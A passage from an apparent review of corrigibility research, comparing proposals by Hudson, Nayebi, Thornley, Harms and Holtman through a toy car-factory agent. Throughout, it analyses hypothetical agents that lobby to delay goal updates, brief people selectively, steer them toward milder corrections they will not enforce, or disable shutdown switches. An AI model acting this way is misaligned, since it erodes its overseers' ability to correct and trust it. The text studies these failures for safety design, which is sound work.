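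*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) objects that the result depends on the agent already trying to optimise a human's utility, and getting an agent to do that is a difficult open problem. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* makes the related point that if a programming error leaves the possible human goals wrongly described, a shutdown command may no longer give the agent information that makes it want to stop.

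We can make that mistake in the factory example by leaving out the possibility that petrol cars are worth −2. The agent is then certain that they are worth 2 points, so it learns nothing from the update and carries on. The correction that failed only in the agent's imagination now actually fails, and people do attack. The agent expects 160 points without lobbying and 168 with it.

People also don't always know whether an action would be good for them. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, reports a finding by Garber and colleagues about a version of the game in which the person and the agent each see only part of the situation. Giving the person more information, or the agent less, can weaken the agent's incentive to wait, because when the agent waits, the person can infer something about what it has seen.

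### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson proposes a four-part transformation that also works for an agent with a badly chosen goal. The only requirement on the original goal is that it places no value on preventing updates for its own sake.

1. People give the agent a real ability to refuse updates at no cost. Every action $a$ then comes in two versions, $a_0$, which refuses any update that arrives, and $a_1$, which accepts it.
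2. For each action, the agent predicts $Q(s, a_0)$, the total that the original goal would earn if the agent took the action and refused updates.
3. The agent receives this prediction as its reward whichever version it chooses, plus a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting.
4. Its discount factor is zero, so it cares only about the immediate reward.

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + \begin{cases} \delta & \text{if } i = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } i = 0 \end{cases}$$

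Suppose an agent's task is worth 100 points and unplugging its off-switch loses it 5. If the agent can refuse a shutdown without losing points, it gains nothing by unplugging the switch, so it predicts 100 points for leaving the switch alone and 95 for unplugging it. The bonus then makes the agent accept the shutdown as well. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it can't raise the reward by first distorting its own predictions.

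Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the set of best actions would stay the same if updates sent through the proper channels were guaranteed not to change the goal. He proves that the transformed goal has this property. The agent also performs as well as before until people send an update, provided that its goal affects the world only through its actions.

In the second factory, the transformed agent lobbies. To find its reward, it predicts what would happen if it refused the electric payload after step 3. People would see that their correction had failed and would attack three steps later. The agent predicts 160 points without lobbying and 168 with it, and the bonus is the same either way. So it delays the update and then accepts it when it comes. This behavior satisfies Hudson's definition of corrigibility, because an agent whose goal was certain to survive the update would lobby too.

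The assumption that the agent loses nothing by refusing is false, because it loses its petrol line if it refuses. If people promised to leave a factory alone when it refused, and the agent could rely on this, the predictions would be 200 and 198 and it wouldn't lobby. But people would then have no remedy against a factory that did refuse. If they intended to break the promise, an agent with exact knowledge would foresee it.

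Hudson tested the transformation in two small grid worlds. In the first, an agent on its way to a goal crosses two tiles that may send it a shutdown signal, and it can disable them beforehand. It ought to accept the signal from only one of them. The transformed agent usually left that tile alone and disabled the other, which agents trained in other ways almost never did. In the second world, an agent earns points for picking fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggers an update that makes it pick only ripe fruit. The transformed agent came closest to the behaviour Hudson wanted, though an agent with a large reward for accepting updates also did well. Neither experiment tests the case that matters here, in which people retaliate against an agent that refuses.

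Hudson acknowledges two other limits. The transformation doesn't discourage an agent from blocking updates if it loses nothing by doing so, so people have to design the update channels to make the agent lose something when it interferes. The transformation also provides only obedience, one of the three properties that Carey and Everitt require, so the original goal would have to ensure that people stay well informed and can safely shut the agent down.

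### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi gives the agent five separate objectives, ranked by priority, and weights them so that no gain on a lower one can make up for violating a higher one.

1. Deference: the agent earns a point if it waits for a person's approval, and loses one if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
2. Access to the off-switch: it loses points if it changes the probability that the switch works.
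3. Truthfulness: it earns a point if everything it tells the person is true, and otherwise loses one.
4. Low impact: it loses points for changing the expected value of a range of other measures, such as whether the power supply still works.
5. The task: it earns its ordinary reward, which can't exceed a bound $B$.

Nayebi's first condition on the weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ is $\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$. Deference then outweighs anything the agent could gain through the third, fourth and fifth objectives together. Nayebi proves that in a one-step version of the off-switch game, the best policy always waits for approval, preserves the switch and tells the truth.

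An agent like this doesn't need to calculate the value of disobeying. Suppose the factory asks for approval before every step, and people approve petrol cars for three steps and refuse them after that. Building petrol cars anyway would violate the first objective, and no number of cars could make up for that, so the agent doesn't base its plans on an attack.

But the agent also receives no compensation when people refuse. Like the baseline agent, it gets a task reward of 130 points if they refuse after step 3 and 138 if it has lobbied for one more step. The third objective prevents it from lobbying with lies, but not from telling people only truths that favour petrol cars. The agent would still wait for approval, and the switch would still work. Whether the fourth objective stops this selective briefing depends on whether the designers thought to include a measure that the briefing changes.

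Nayebi suggests measuring truthfulness with tests of factual accuracy, but a selective briefing would pass them. His guarantee that people benefit also assumes that they refuse an action whenever refusing is better given what they know, and a selective briefing works by changing what they know.

A second theorem extends the guarantee to many steps and to agents that learn their objectives imperfectly. It bounds the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. However, the conditions as stated in 2025 are very restrictive. Nayebi requires three safety margins, the third of which is at most $\alpha_4$, to exceed

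$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\left(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5\right).$$

Since $\alpha_4$ is the smallest of the first four weights, the sum in brackets is more than $4\alpha_4$. The condition can therefore hold only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is below 1, so $\gamma$ must be below $1/9$. Holtman's agents use 0.9. The bound also contains the factor $1 + \gamma^{-1} + \gamma^{-2} + \dots$, with one term for each step. When $\gamma$ is below $1/9$, this factor multiplies the agent's errors by more than 400 million over ten steps. The one-step theorem doesn't have this problem, but in a one-step game people have no chance to notice that a correction has failed and try something else.

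### Having no preference about how long to run

Elliott Thornley proposes giving agents incomplete preferences. Such an agent can prefer one course of events to another if the agent runs for the same length of time in both, but it has no preference between courses in which it runs for different lengths of time. In Hudson's summary, the agent decides as though it can't affect how long it will keep acting, so it doesn't try to avoid shutdown to gain time.

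Hudson notes that changing an agent's goal is much like shutting it down and replacing it with another agent. So although an update doesn't shorten the factory's life, we can treat the number of steps before the new payload takes effect as the length of the first agent's life. If that length is fixed, lobbying lowers the agent's total from 60 points to 58 over three steps, or from 80 to 78 over four. The agent gives up a car and gains nothing, so it doesn't lobby.

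The remaining possibility is that the update never takes effect and the first agent runs for all ten steps. This is the world of the failed correction. People attack after step 6, and lobbying raises the agent's total from 160 to 168. If the agent gives this case a weight $w$ and the three-step case the rest, lobbying changes its expected total by

$$8w - 2(1-w) = 10w - 2.$$

The agent lobbies if $w$ is above 0.2. In an ordinary calculation, $w$ would be the probability that the update fails, which is close to zero if the terminal works. But an agent that disregards the probabilities of different lengths may give that failure much more weight. Hudson objects more generally that very unlikely events can heavily influence such an agent's choices, which may make it perform badly or resist correction. Whether the agent lobbies in this factory depends on how the designers set the weights.

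### Steering people towards a particular correction

Most of these designs address whether and when a correction happens. Alex Turner has argued that an agent may also influence which correction it receives. An agent could accept every update and still have steered people toward the one it prefers.

The balancing term already keeps the agent from gaining by making the new payload more generous, but in the second factory the agent can still gain by changing how much people care.

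Suppose people are about to upload the electric payload, but the agent could give up a car in step 1 to interest them in a milder one, which lowers the value of each petrol car by half a point. People care so little about this change that they would do nothing if it failed. The value of the new payload cancels in either case. After the milder update, there is no attack in the virtual future, so the old payload is worth 140 points there instead of 100. The agent gets 160 points in total if it leaves people alone and 198 if it steers them.

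The 38-point gain is almost five times what the agent gets from delaying the electric payload by a step. Hudson's agent has the same incentive, because its reward depends on what would follow a refusal, and refusing the milder update has no consequences. In both designs, the agent does best if people ask only for changes they wouldn't enforce.

Max Harms proposes making corrigibility an agent's only goal. The agent would then have no separate goal, such as building petrol cars, that it might mislead people to protect. But it would still need a measure of how well it serves people, and a simple measure can bring back the incentive to manipulate them. Suppose that, over ten steps, the agent earns a point for each step in which the factory builds what people currently want, and that switching from petrol to electric cars stops production for one step. The agent earns 9 points if people change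 their minds after step 3, but 10 if it persuades them never to change their minds. To avoid this, the measure would have to depend on what people would have wanted without the agent's influence, which requires the same kind of estimate as a path-specific objective.

### The dispute over partial suppression

Holtman thinks a safety measure can be worth having even if it leaves some incentive in place. He borrows this view from engineers of physical systems, who combine several independent layers of protection that fail in different ways. Other layers, such as a carefully written first payload or a penalty for restraining people, would have to cover some of what the balancing term misses. His earlier paper compares this layered approach with the safety of nuclear plants and aircraft, for which regulators require several layers and often outside audits.

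He also names an advantage that matters to governments, which is that an agent indifferent to correction doesn't care how long a society takes to discover a problem, argue about it and decide what to do. The second factory is an exception, since the agent there gains from every step the people spend deliberating.

Soares and colleagues set a stricter standard. They want an agent whose reasoning contains no motive to control people, so that it never searches for ways around its safeguards. Such a search would weaken the comparison with aircraft. If two layers each fail independently in one case out of a hundred, both fail in one case out of ten thousand. But unlike metal fatigue, an agent that stands to gain when both layers fail will search for that case.

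Holtman's best reply is probably that an agent with little to gain from manipulating people has little reason to search for ways to do it. In his 25-step factory, the balanced agent gained less than 4 points by lobbying. If every lobbying action used up a little more of the factory's output, the agent might not lobby at all. His approach is also practical, because people can install a partial safeguard while still looking for a complete one.

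But nothing in his design keeps the motive to manipulate small. The agent that steers people towards a milder update has the same balancing term and faces the same threat of an attack, and it gains 38 points. To judge whether the other layers are strong enough, designers would need to know the most the agent could gain from any form of influence. That depends on what people would do after each possible correction failed, which they may not have decided.
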